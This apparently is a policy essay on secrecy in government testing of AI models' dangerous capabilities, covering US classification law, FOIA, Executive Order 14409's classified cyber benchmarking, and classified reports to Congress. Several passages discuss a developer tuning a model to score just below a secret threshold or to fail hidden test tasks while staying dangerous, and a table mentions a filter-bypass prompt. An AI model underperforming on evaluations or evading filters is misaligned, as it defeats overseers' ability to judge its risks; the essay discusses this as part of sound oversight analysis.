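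In 1979, the government tested this rule against the magazine *The Progressive*. Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a security clearance, had used published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants to write an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. When the magazine sought comment on the technical content, the Energy Department concluded that the article contained Restricted Data, and the government went to court to stop publication.

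The magazine argued that the information was already public and that the First Amendment protected its right to print it. The government replied that some of the article's content had never been public. It also argued that collecting and explaining public facts could make them dangerous, an early version of the mosaic argument.

On 26 March 1979, Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction against publication. He did not think the article would let somebody build a bomb at home, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war.

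The case then became harder for the government. A researcher found mistakenly declassified reports containing sensitive weapons information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library. In September, a Madison newspaper published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, with much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and the magazine printed the article in its November issue. No appeals court ever decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional as applied to a private person's own work.

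Of the four premises for withholding, the second was the hardest to defend, because determined amateurs could find the information elsewhere. The article could still have been harmful, since a clear explanation can save a reader months of work even when every fact in it is available in libraries.

Under this rule, a developer that asks its own model how to design a nuclear weapon may create Restricted Data on its own computers if the model gives a correct, non-public answer. Its evaluators might be unable to find out whether this has happened, because anyone who could confirm the answer would reveal classified knowledge by confirming it. The prudent course is to let cleared government specialists run the test and give the developer a limited result, such as whether to strengthen its filters.

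American law has no equivalent rule for biology or cyber attacks. A private finding about a pathogen starts out unclassified, so the biosecurity board in the H5N1 affair could only recommend removing the methods from the papers. Congress could extend the nuclear rule to these fields, but that would probably cover much ordinary research. A description of a software flaw is useful to every programmer who has to repair it, whereas very few people outside government need bomb designs.

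### Requests under freedom-of-information law

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records and sue if the agency refuses. The act doesn't cover a developer's own files, so a member of the public could request CAISI's copy of a company's risk report but not the company's own copy.

Four exemptions are most likely to matter for a report on dangerous capabilities:

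- Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified under an executive order.
- Exemption 3 covers information that another statute requires agencies to withhold, including Restricted Data.
- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency has obtained from outside government.
- Exemption 5 covers certain internal documents, including drafts and advice that officials exchange before they make a decision.

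Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum asked Congress when voluntarily shared information could become public, and Exemption 4 bears on that question. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The Court left open whether the promise is necessary. A developer's unpublished test methods could easily qualify. CAISI's own conclusion about the model would originate inside government, so the exemption would protect it only where it revealed something the company had supplied.

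The deliberative part of Exemption 5 lets officials argue frankly about a draft without every discarded sentence becoming public. It normally doesn't protect a final decision, or facts that an agency can separate from the advice. An agency may be able to withhold an official's recommendation against releasing a model, but it may have to disclose the score behind that recommendation. Since 2016, an agency that withholds a record under the exemption must also reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, unless another law forbids disclosure.

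An agency must release any portion of a report that it can reasonably separate from exempt material, and must normally show how much it has deleted and under which exemption. Under Executive Order 13526, it may refuse to confirm that a document exists only if the document's existence is itself classified. Officials may classify a document after somebody has requested it, but the agency head, the deputy or a designated senior official must take part in or direct the decision, document by document.

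If the requester sues, the court can require an itemised list of what the agency has withheld and why. Lawyers call this a Vaughn index, after *Vaughn v. Rosen*, a 1973 appeals court decision. An entry for an invented CAISI report might read:

> Two paragraphs on page 4 of Document 12 are withheld under Exemption 1 because they are classified Secret. They contain instructions that led the model to exploit an unpatched flaw in commercial software, but no scores or conclusions. Releasing them would let others use the same instructions before the vendor has issued a patch.

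Like the better redaction note in the brewery example, this entry gives the reader a specific claim to dispute. The requester might reply that the vendor issued the patch last week. Under the state AI laws, requesting a developer's unredacted report doesn't entitle anyone to a comparable list.

Judges may also read the disputed pages in private. Congress gave them this power for classified documents in 1974, after the Supreme Court had ruled that they could not question a document's classification. Judges still give substantial weight to an agency's sworn account of the danger, and courts in Washington accept it if it seems logical or plausible. This deference is partly sensible, because a judge has no independent way to predict what a foreign intelligence service could do with a test result. However, an official can often write a plausible account even when the case for secrecy is weak.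 Detailed entries in the index are the requester's best protection, since a specific claim is easier to contradict.

Besides using FOIA, anyone may ask an agency to review a particular classified document for declassification, according to the Department of Commerce, with some exceptions such as nuclear data. People who already have lawful access are "encouraged and expected" to challenge a classification they believe is wrong. A developer's cleared employees could therefore challenge the classification of a test they had helped with, though they would have to protect the information until they received an answer.

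### The British equivalents

The UK government marks information as Official, Secret or Top Secret under an administrative policy, and most government business is Official. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for officials and government contractors to make certain damaging disclosures in areas such as defence and intelligence. Whether a disclosure is damaging depends on what it would do, and the marking alone doesn't decide this.

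The Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers UK AISI because it is part of central government. Officials who rely on the national security or commercial interests exemption must normally weigh secrecy against the public interest in release, which American agencies don't have to do under the corresponding exemptions. Information that comes from or relates to the intelligence agencies has an absolute exemption, so officials can withhold it without weighing the public interest. The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, one of those agencies, so if it helped UK AISI with a cyber evaluation, much of the resulting report might fall under the absolute exemption. A requester can complain to the Information Commissioner without going to court, and then appeal to a tribunal.

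### How much is wrongly classified

Most people who have studied the American system think officials classify too much, but good measurements are scarce. The Information Security Oversight Office inspected five agencies in fiscal 2024 and found errors in 34% of the 161 classified documents it reviewed. The most frequent error was a missing list of sources, so the 34% isn't a rate of overclassification. Four of the five agencies also mainly used other agencies' secrets, so they may not represent the large intelligence agencies that produce most secrets.

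The same inspectors read nine classification guides from the Commerce and State departments and a defence research agency line by line. Eight had some deficiency. Three gave no specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision to the guide's user. A vague guide is more worrying than a missing source list, because it can cause information to be classified unnecessarily in every document that relies on it.

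Other evidence comes from individual cases. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president and Congress, points to 17 interview transcripts from the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a 7,000-word summary of earlier intelligence reporting. Both were still secret more than two decades later, against the commission's stated wishes. The board chose these examples because they were historically important and troubling, so they can't show how common the problem is. To estimate that, an independent reviewer would have to draw a random sample of classified documents and judge whether releasing each one would cause the damage its marking implies.

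Money and incentives help explain overclassification. According to the Congressional Research Service, agencies outside the main intelligence services estimated that classification cost them $8.8 billion in fiscal 2009, including $44.7 million, or about 0.5%, for declassification. Auditors had not checked those estimates, but modest errors could not explain such a large gap. Officials can face sanctions for classifying too much as well as for releasing secrets, but few people ever learn about an unnecessary secret, whereas a leak usually has an identifiable victim and culprit.

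Officials reply that they can't undo a mistaken release. *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes a former official who warned that careless declassification could mean "blowing up cyber exploits", damaging foreign relationships or getting people killed. Under the rules, an agency can reclassify information it has properly released only if, among other things, it can recover the information without drawing undue attention to it. That is rarely possible once a document is online.

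The officials' argument that disclosure can't be undone is stronger for attack code or the name of a source than for conclusions and scores. Withholding information can also cause irreversible harm. If officials classify a warning about hospital networks and an attacker finds the weakness a month later, declassifying the warning won't restore the hospitals' data. The argument therefore supports reviewing dangerous details carefully, but deciding quickly on anything defenders need.

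### One cyber evaluation, piece by piece

Suppose the National Security Agency (NSA) and CAISI test a model called N two months before its developer plans to sell it. The model attacks a copy of a real water company's network, whose control software has a flaw that the vendor hasn't yet patched. An NSA official with the authority to classify could reasonably mark the report as follows.

| Piece | What the report contains | Marking | Reason |
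| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conclusion | Model N can take over a weakly defended water network without human help | Open | Water companies need the warning, and it gives no method |
| Score | Full takeover in 4 of 20 attempts | Open | It is hard to describe any damage the number would cause |
| Threshold | The testers recommend extra safeguards above 2 takeovers in 20 attempts | Open | Readers need it to judge the score, and it reveals nothing about the water network |
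| Method | Attempts, computing budget and tools, including one secret NSA tool | Open, except the paragraph on the NSA tool, which is Secret | The tool would reveal an intelligence method |
| Test items | A copy of the network, including the unpatched flaw | Secret until the vendor issues a patch and the company installs it | An attacker could use the details against the real network |
| Raw model outputs | Transcripts of all 20 attempts | Secret until the same event, then review for mentions of the NSA tool | The successful transcripts are instructions for an attack, and the failures may reveal the flaw too |
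| Weaknesses found in safeguards | A prompt that bypasses the model's filter, which the developer found and shared | Unclassified, but confidential until repaired | The government neither found the weakness nor owns it |

The official should still check what the open passages reveal together. If only one water company uses the type of network described in the method section, the report would identify that company as a vulnerable target without naming it. The official should first try describing the network more vaguely, which would protect the company without hiding the score.

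Whether the threshold may be classified is more debatable. A developer that knew the exact number could train its model to score just below it on this test, which is a reason to keep the developer from practising on the test items. The official could classify the number only by describing how its release could damage national security, and a developer's efforts to avoid extra safeguards might not qualify as such damage.

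If the government's testers had found the filter bypass themselves, they could probably classify it. That might be a mistake, because most of the engineers who would fix the filter probably lack security clearances. The testers could instead leave it unclassified and send it to the developer under a nondisclosure agreement, which would keep the prompt from the public while the engineers fixed the filter.

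## Secret tests, thresholds and results in the United States in 2026

The official in the Model N example marked each part of the report separately and left most of it open. The US government has kept more secret. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which requires agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models. Five months later, the public still could not read the threshold for closer review, the rules of that review or CAISI's recent results on American models.

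A government that tests models can keep secret the test items, the threshold, the results, and its procedure for dealing with developers. Officials have strong reasons for hiding the test items, but those reasons do little to justify hiding the other three.

### Why the case for secret test items doesn't extend far

Scale AI kept its chemistry questions private but published the results of testing about 30 frontier models on them. The models were typically about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. They also answered most questions even when they recognised that the answer might serve a harmful purpose. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that keeping the data private lets people "trust the results". *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a government platform that will also grade models on exclusive data.

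Fenkell's argument depends on somebody seeing the results. Hiding the questions makes a published score more reliable, but if officials don't publish the score, only they and the people they choose to tell benefit from that reliability.

A model can't improve its score by memorising the threshold. The best argument for keeping the threshold secret is that developers could aim just below it, as in the Model N example. That is a reason to hide it from developers, so a government that told developers but not the public would be withholding it from the wrong group.

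Large developers may also be able to work out the threshold, because the order lets developers ask the government whether a model is covered. For example, if a developer asks about three models that scored 40%, 55% and 70% on its own cyber tests, and officials reply that only the 70% model is covered, the developer learns roughly where the threshold lies. A small company with one model would learn much less by asking.

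Depending on how officials word it, a threshold might also reveal which attacks the government's own networks could not withstand. A foreign intelligence service would learn very little from "can take over a weakly defended office network without human help", but it could learn a lot from a threshold that names a military system. Officials could publish a general description and classify the exact number.

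Results are harder to handle because a long series of detailed scores can reveal a hidden test. A developer that submits many versions of its model and sees the score on every task could adjust the model to fail those tasks and stay below the threshold while remaining dangerous at others. Officials can limit the number of submissions or give the developer only a broad band, such as "low" or "high". The developer learns nothing new when the final score is published. A better reason to withhold a high score is that it might attract thieves, but this applies mainly before the model is on sale.

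The procedure covers who may submit a model, how long officials keep it, who decides, and how they choose which companies get early access. Publishing it would not help a model cheat on the tests. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, said there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works (Mitchell 2026, in *SCOOP*).

Chilson goes slightly too far. Thieves would know where to look for an unreleased model if they had a list of the companies with early access, and a description of the secure rooms where officials test it might help them get in. These are good reasons to remove the company names and security arrangements from a document and publish the rest.

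The best argument for hiding all four together is that each can reveal something about the others. A list of covered models reveals roughly where the threshold is, and scores for each task reveal what the test contains. If the NSA builds its tests from what it knows about real networks, even a summary could show an adversary where the agency has been looking. An official who classifies everything doesn't have to foresee every such combination. This version of the mosaic argument is fairly convincing for detailed results on unreleased models, but much less so for a rule on how many days a review may last, unless the official can name the other facts that would make the rule dangerous to disclose.

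### The wording of the order

The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) treats the four kinds of secrecy differently.

| What might be secret | Wording of the order | Position in early November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test items | Part of the "classified benchmarking process" in section 3(a) | Secret |
| Threshold | Officials determine it through the same process | Unpublished |
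| Results | Officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" | CAISI's reports halted since June, with one known exception in July |
| Procedure | A voluntary framework under section 3(b), with no mention of classification | Text withheld in full |

The classified process in section 3(a) is meant to assess models' advanced cyber capabilities and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting several other officials. Because "classified" describes the whole process, an official could read it as covering the questions, the threshold and every score. But the order doesn't directly classify any particular score or number, and an official who wanted to classify one would presumably still have to meet the ordinary conditions for classification.

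The clause on sharing assessments is vague because "as appropriate" sets no deadline or standard. Office of Senator Budd (2026) reads the order as letting the NSA's director decide when sharing is appropriate, but the sentence that gives the director a decision seems to be about the threshold. The mention of "researchers" suggests that the drafters expected some results to leave the government. Many outside researchers have no security clearance, so at least some of what officials share with them would have to be unclassified.

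Section 3(b) orders a voluntary framework through which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" that get it early. The section requires confidentiality and nondisclosure terms for access to the models, which protect the developer's property, but it doesn't require anyone to keep the framework's own terms confidential. The government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, and the public may not get it until some time after that.

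The order neither requires nor forbids a report to Congress or the public, so officials could publish an unclassified account of the threshold or the framework without amending the order.

The order's benchmarking also covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was bad at hacking but good at designing pathogens would not become a covered frontier model through this process. Even a good case for classifying cyber tests would not be a reason to withhold CAISI's findings on biology or chemistry.

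Secrecy about American models predates the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that NIST's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI made no provision for public transparency about the tests. CAISI could publish under those agreements but was not required to.

### From the halt to the lawsuit

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented the order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which reproduces the article, attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the matter. CAISI continued to test models and coordinate with other agencies. White House officials had also made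 it remove an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

On 26 June, Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He supported a role for the NSA but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers and that the leading American developers trust CAISI's experts.

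The halt had at least one exception. On 23 July, CAISI and UK AISI published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

Officials finished the framework around 1 August, the order's deadline, and presented it to companies at the White House on 4 August. The companies included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller ones, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The administration had no plans to publish the framework.

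The public knows about the framework's contents through leaks. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present a national security risk. A source told her that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready for launch, and several agencies would share the review. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were outside the framework, although Mitchell's sources said officials were considering adding them.

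Readers can learn little from such reports. For example, according to a leak reported by Axios, "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. To Nolan, this seems to mean the developer's own staff, which would make it an important new limit on how companies use unreleased models internally. If it means government employees, it is an ordinary security precaution. The seven-page text would presumably show which employees are meant.

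Protect Democracy, a non-profit that litigates against what it considers abuses of executive power, requested the framework under FOIA on 7 August. The group wanted the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the arrangement. It sued on 1 September in the federal court in Washington, D.C. (Berg, 2026, *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*). *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) lists the defendants as Cairncross's office, Kratsios's office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments.

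In a letter on 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. They included the Center for American Progress on the left and Americans for Prosperity on the right. The signatories accepted that officials may have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but asked for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the signatories, has posted the letter online (ARI, 2026).

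By mid-September, the government had released 132 pages in response to the lawsuit, with almost all of the text greyed out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in the pages except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the conversation.

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four categories of record. On 30 October, Cairncross's office refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the office refused despite a September agreement between the two sides. As of early November, no court appears to have ruled on the refusal.

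CAISI's independence was also shrinking. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. Cairncross would then oversee both the testers and the office withholding the testing rules. On 8 November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had no permanent leader and had still not resumed publishing. A group of senators had asked why in a letter on 3 August.

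### The administration's reasons

Officials have given few reasons in public. A White House spokeswoman responded to the June report by praising Cairncross and describing AI policy as a "whole-of-government effort", but did not explain why CAISI had to stop publishing. Most of the other reasons come from unnamed sources and from the letter of 30 October.

The halt reportedly happened because officials were still implementing the order. This made some sense in June, because a new CAISI report might have disclosed a method that the NSA was about to classify. But the order set a deadline of 1 August for the benchmarking process and the framework, so a temporary halt that continues for three months after that date needs a new explanation.

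According to Mitchell, defenders of keeping the framework private cite national security and say the document is still changing. Publishing an early version might lead companies to plan around rules that officials are about to replace, or attract lobbyists before officials have learnt from the first reviews. However, the developers already have to plan around the current version, and officials could date the text and warn that it may change.

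Semafor's *View* offers a more sympathetic explanation. Its columnist concedes that nobody would trust secret tests for medicines or cars, but thinks the government doesn't have much of a safety test to hide yet. He believes the framework is really meant to give the government a head start in understanding what new models can do, including in offensive cyber operations, and that officials would want to keep what they learn private anyway.

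The columnist may be right about the purpose, and protecting knowledge of offensive operations is a good reason for secrecy. But a framework can give the government 30 days with a model without disclosing what the NSA learns in that time. If the framework has little in it, publishing it would be embarrassing, but the classification rules bar officials from classifying information to prevent embarrassment.

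### What the secrecy costs

Some companies know more about the framework than others. Forlini's sources said smaller companies were at the White House on 4 August, but a source told Nolan that only a handful were in the room when officials discussed the framework. A small developer that wasn't there can't easily tell whether to plan for a month's delay before a launch, which matters more to a company short of money. It may also lose customers to rivals whose models look "government-approved". The coalition letter warns that large companies could use their knowledge to entrench themselves.

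The effect on most small companies is probably modest for now. Few of them train models near the frontier, and one that does can ask the government whether its model is covered. Companies that release open-weight models aren't subject to the review, but Nolan reports that some don't know whether they could volunteer for it if their customers wanted them to.

Secrecy also makes the review less useful abroad. A European health ministry choosing an AI system might hear that the US government reviewed a model before release. Without knowing the threshold or procedure, the ministry can't tell whether officials found the model safe, found it dangerous and asked for fixes, or ran out of time. It could reasonably give more weight to a less thorough test with published results. UK AISI's reports can supply some of the missing information where the two governments test the same models.

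The most serious problem is that outsiders can't check the government's judgement while the threshold and the results are both secret. The government has only a short record in this field. The NSA knows a great deal about breaking into networks, but deciding how capable a model must be to trigger a review also means weighing security against delay. Officials will hold up harmless models if the threshold is too low and miss dangerous ones if it is too high. The Congressional Research Service adds that the order leaves unclear which organisations should do the technical work and with what resources.

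In June, officials used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, then worked with the company on its security before allowing the models back. This was the closest thing to a public test of the government's judgement, but outsiders can't tell from the published record whether officials prevented a disaster or overreacted to a minor weakness.

Critics who want the framework published disagree about what it is likely to contain. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, expects an arbitrary licensing system. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat and co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants stronger oversight by a civilian agency. Reading the text would help people assess both criticisms.

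### Secret rules and freedom-of-information law

Some accounts overstate the secrecy. The order uses the word "classified" only for the benchmarking process, but Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) reported in August that both the testing process and the framework would remain classified. Allen writes that the administration set up the arrangement without "legal authority of any kind" and is choosing which companies can release their products. But section 3(c) rules out reading the order as authority for a mandatory licence, and a president doesn't normally need a special statute to invite companies to cooperate. Allen's point about pressure is stronger, because after the export controls on Mythos and Fable, a developer might doubt that it could safely decline a voluntary review.

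Other critics made the opposite mistake of treating release as almost certain. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request, told Mitchell that the agencies have no executive privilege and that final decisions of this kind are "textbook public records". FOIA applies to these records, which is why the government had to search for them, list them and give reasons. But the act's exemptions may still block both requests.

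Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the letter of 30 October and its Vaughn index, the itemised list of what the government withheld. The 30 records run to 60 pages:

- The framework itself, dated 31 July, is seven pages long. The government relies on Exemptions 1, 3 and 5 to withhold it.
- The only record offered on legal authority is an unfinished executive order about AI security from 24 May, also seven pages long. The government cites Exemption 5.
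- Another 28 records, mostly emails to developers, identify trusted partners cleared to use a model before release. The government cites Exemptions 1, 3 and 4.

The claim for the emails looks partly reasonable. The government says the partners' names come from confidential customer lists, which are the sort of commercial information Exemption 4 protects. The names could also help thieves.

The government's grounds for withholding the framework are easier to dispute. Exemption 5 covers communications within and between agencies. Its protection for officials' deliberations still covers drafts and advice after a decision, but it doesn't normally cover the document that sets out the final decision or policy. The White House has described the framework as final, and the August meeting was held to show it to companies. Under Exemption 3, the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing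 Act of 2015, which mainly protects cyber-threat information that companies share. Rules that officials wrote for companies don't obviously qualify, though some passages might contain such information.

The remaining exemption is Exemption 1, which covers classified information. According to the letter, disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security, a phrase that falls between the usual tests for Secret and Top Secret. If officials had already classified the text on 4 August, the executives who saw it should have had clearances. If officials classified it after Protect Democracy's request on 7 August, a senior official should have taken part in the decision. Protect Democracy can ask the court to find out who classified the text and when.

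The government also claims that it can't reasonably separate any releasable passage from the 60 pages. That is hard to believe about the framework, since the published order already outlines it. A sentence repeating that participation is voluntary, for example, could hardly harm anyone. But judges usually defer to a plausible account of danger, so Protect Democracy could lose even if it has the better argument about several pages.

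The index has already made a few details public, including the framework's title, length and date. It lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that Protect Democracy had asked about. GOLD EAGLE appears to be the clearinghouse the order created to coordinate repairs to software flaws. The terms may not exist, or the search may have missed them.

### Publishing mainly on Chinese models

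Before the halt, CAISI had published two evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* appeared on 30 September 2025, and *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* on 1 May 2026. Budd, who cites both, praised CAISI for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones and for describing security weaknesses that businesses could avoid. The only assessment known to have appeared during the halt was also of a Chinese model.

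Selective publication can mislead readers even when every published figure is accurate. Suppose an agency tests ten American and ten Chinese models, finds that six in each group give dangerous help, and publishes only the Chinese results. Many readers will conclude that American models are safer, and a business might replace a Chinese model with an American one that has the same weakness.

The imbalance exists partly because anyone can download and test an open-weight model, so CAISI doesn't need the developer's permission or a confidentiality agreement. But as a result, CAISI publishes most about models that outsiders can examine for themselves and least about unreleased American models, which only the developers, their chosen testers and a few governments can examine.

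Comparisons with American models give readers only some information about those models. The Kimi K3 assessment reported a single average for the unnamed American models, which showed that they were very good at attacking a simulated network, but not which was best or how well that model's safeguards worked. A high score for a dangerous capability is a warning as well as an achievement, so a report meant to show an American lead may also show that the American models are more dangerous.

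One-sided publication also weakens the warnings about Chinese models. A foreign buyer who never sees CAISI criticise an American product may dismiss its criticism of DeepSeek as trade promotion, even when the criticism is correct. Publishing with UK AISI makes that suspicion harder to maintain. CAISI could also add a sentence to each report, such as "We ran the same tests on four American models and are not publishing the results." That would reveal no score, method or company, and would stop readers from mistaking missing results for good ones.

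## Classified annexes and reports to legislatures

Hickok (2026) points out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that Executive Order 14409 does not call for an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Congress could pass a law requiring a report, which would probably be unclassified with an optional classified annex, as is usual in American statutes.

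### What the annex formula leaves open

U.S. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI security bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, contains a typical provision for classified annexes. One of the reports it requires "shall be submitted in unclassified form, but may include a classified annex".

The formula doesn't limit how much may go into the annex, so an agency could send a one-page letter with 200 classified pages attached. The agency decides what to move. It has to follow the ordinary classification rules, but nobody outside the executive branch has to agree with its choices. The formula also doesn't require the open part to contain the main finding. For example, an agency that had tested six models could write:

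> The Center tested several advanced models this year and shared its assessments with their developers. Further information is in the classified annex.

If the annex reported that four of the six models could take over a hospital's network, the agency would still have complied.

Agencies can also keep unclassified reports from the public. The Pentagon's operational test office, which checks whether new weapons work in realistic conditions, reports to Congress every year. Its report for fiscal 2021 came in two unclassified editions, one for the public and a fuller one marked as controlled unclassified information. The public edition appeared in January 2022. That March, the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, published the controlled pages on the F-35 fighter.

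The test office had a legitimate reason to be careful, because an enemy could use a list of a weapon's weaknesses. But marking a passage as controlled, unlike classifying it, doesn't require officials to describe how its release would damage national security. CAISI could likewise send Congress a complete unclassified report that the public never sees.

The Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act, enacted in December 2022, partly closes this gap. It requires agencies to submit the reports they owe Congress for publication on a government website, but lets them remove anything they could withhold under FOIA. It doesn't cover the intelligence agencies, so a report from the Commerce Department would probably appear on the website in some form, while one from the NSA might not.

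The law that requires a report also specifies who receives it, usually by naming committees. If it names only the intelligence committees, the members who write most AI legislation may not know that the report's classified annex exists.

### What a member of Congress can do with an annex

Holding office entitles members of Congress to read classified material without a security clearance, although House members must first sign an oath not to disclose it. In practice, the committee that holds an annex controls who sees it, and members of other committees may have to ask for access. Members read the annex in a secure room, without their phones, and normally leave any notes behind.

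Staff need clearances and a reason to see the particular document. Committee staff do much of the technical reading, while members' personal aides often have narrower access. A member also can't send the annex to a university computer scientist to ask whether the test was any good.

Members outside the committee that receives an annex may not get to read it, even when the executive branch wants them to. In 2011, before Congress voted to renew parts of the Patriot Act, the Justice Department gave the intelligence committees a classified paper on the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records and asked them to make it available to all members. The House committee did not offer it to other members, many of whom then voted without knowing the programme existed.

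The US Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in the course of their legislative work. In 1971, Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, aloud at a subcommittee meeting. The Supreme Court held in *Gravel v. United States* (1972) that he could not be prosecuted for this, but that the protection did not cover his arrangements with a private publisher. Each chamber can still punish its members, for example by removing them from a committee. A member who discloses a classified annex may also find it harder to see later ones.

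**Voting to disclose.** Both chambers have a procedure for publishing secrets that their intelligence committees hold. In outline, it works like this:

1. The committee votes that disclosure would serve the public interest.
2. If the executive branch wants the information kept secret, the president has five days to object personally in writing.
3. If the president objects, the committee can refer the matter to the full chamber, which debates it in closed session and votes.

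The House committee used the first step in January 2018 to release a memo by its Republican staff about the surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser. President Trump approved the release, so the House didn't have to vote. Neither chamber appears ever to have overridden a president's objection this way. The procedure was written for the intelligence committees, so a science or commerce committee that wanted to publish part of an AI annex would have a much less clear route.

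A committee can also ask the executive branch to declassify a passage. The Public Interest Declassification Board may review such requests, but it can only make recommendations to the president.

### Telling legislators but not the public

Giving a secret finding to legislators seems an attractive compromise. A few hundred elected people learn about the danger and attackers don't. The argument for it has three premises:

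1. Legislators can understand the material.
2. They can act on it.
3. Voters can hold them to account for what they do.

Legislators have to read a classified report to understand it. In October 2002, shortly before Congress voted to authorise war with Iraq, intelligence agencies gave it a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes that ran to about 90 pages. The Washington Post later reported that no more than six senators had read past the five-page summary. The government also published an unclassified paper on the same subject. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that the unclassified paper had left out many of the caveats in the classified version. Members who relied on it were therefore more likely to think that the evidence was solid.

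AI evaluations are harder to interpret in some ways, because a score means little without the method, and Congress has few people who could check it. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, though the Government Accountability Office now does some similar work.

To decide what powers and money the testers should have, legislators mainly need the conclusion, the threshold and some idea of how confident the testers are. Officials usually have the weakest reasons to classify those parts of a report. The prompts and transcripts that belong in a classified annex are the parts legislators are least able to use. They become useful when somebody disputes the conclusion, and then legislators need expert help.

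Congress can respond to a classified annex by holding hearings, demanding documents, changing budgets or passing laws. The intelligence committees can change a secret programme's budget through a classified schedule. Passing an ordinary law is harder, because most of the members whose votes are needed will not have read the annex, and the bill's supporters can't cite the best evidence in public.

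Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, knew about the telephone programme. He warned the Senate in May 2011 that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government was interpreting the Patriot Act, but he could not explain why, and Congress renewed the law. The press revealed the programme in June 2013, using documents that the contractor Edward Snowden had leaked, and Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. Although Wyden understood the programme and cared about it, he changed very little until the public learned of it. This is only one case, and officials maintained that the leak did serious harm.

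Public information has prompted some action on AI, though not yet much law. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* describes a September 2026 letter in which ten House members from both parties asked for immediate legislation. They cited incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed, and complained about relying on "self-selected public reporting". The House was about to recess until after the midterm elections. Secrecy did not delay Congress in this case, so a better classified annex would not have made it act faster.

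Voters can't hold a legislator to account for ignoring a warning in a classified annex as they could for a public one, because they can't know that the legislator read it or that it existed. A legislator who acted on the warning may also be unable to explain an unpopular vote. Members of the same committee can put some pressure on one another, but they may share reasons for staying quiet, such as a large AI company in their state.

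The premises are most plausible for narrow details. If the NSA used a secret tool in a test, it is sensible to let a few legislators ask whether the tool was lawful and worth its cost. The premises are weak for a conclusion such as "current models can take over a water company's network", because those who would have to act on it include every water company.

Giving a report's conclusions only to legislators is still better than giving them to nobody. It makes it harder for the agency to deny later that it knew, and may encourage the agency to take more care. But a classified annex does harm if its existence persuades everyone else that Congress is dealing with the problem.

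### Marked gaps in British reports

The UK's Intelligence and Security Committee offers a different compromise. The prime minister nominates its nine members from both Houses of Parliament, and Parliament appoints them. They read classified material from MI5, MI6, GCHQ and some other bodies, and publish reports with three asterisks wherever they have removed something.

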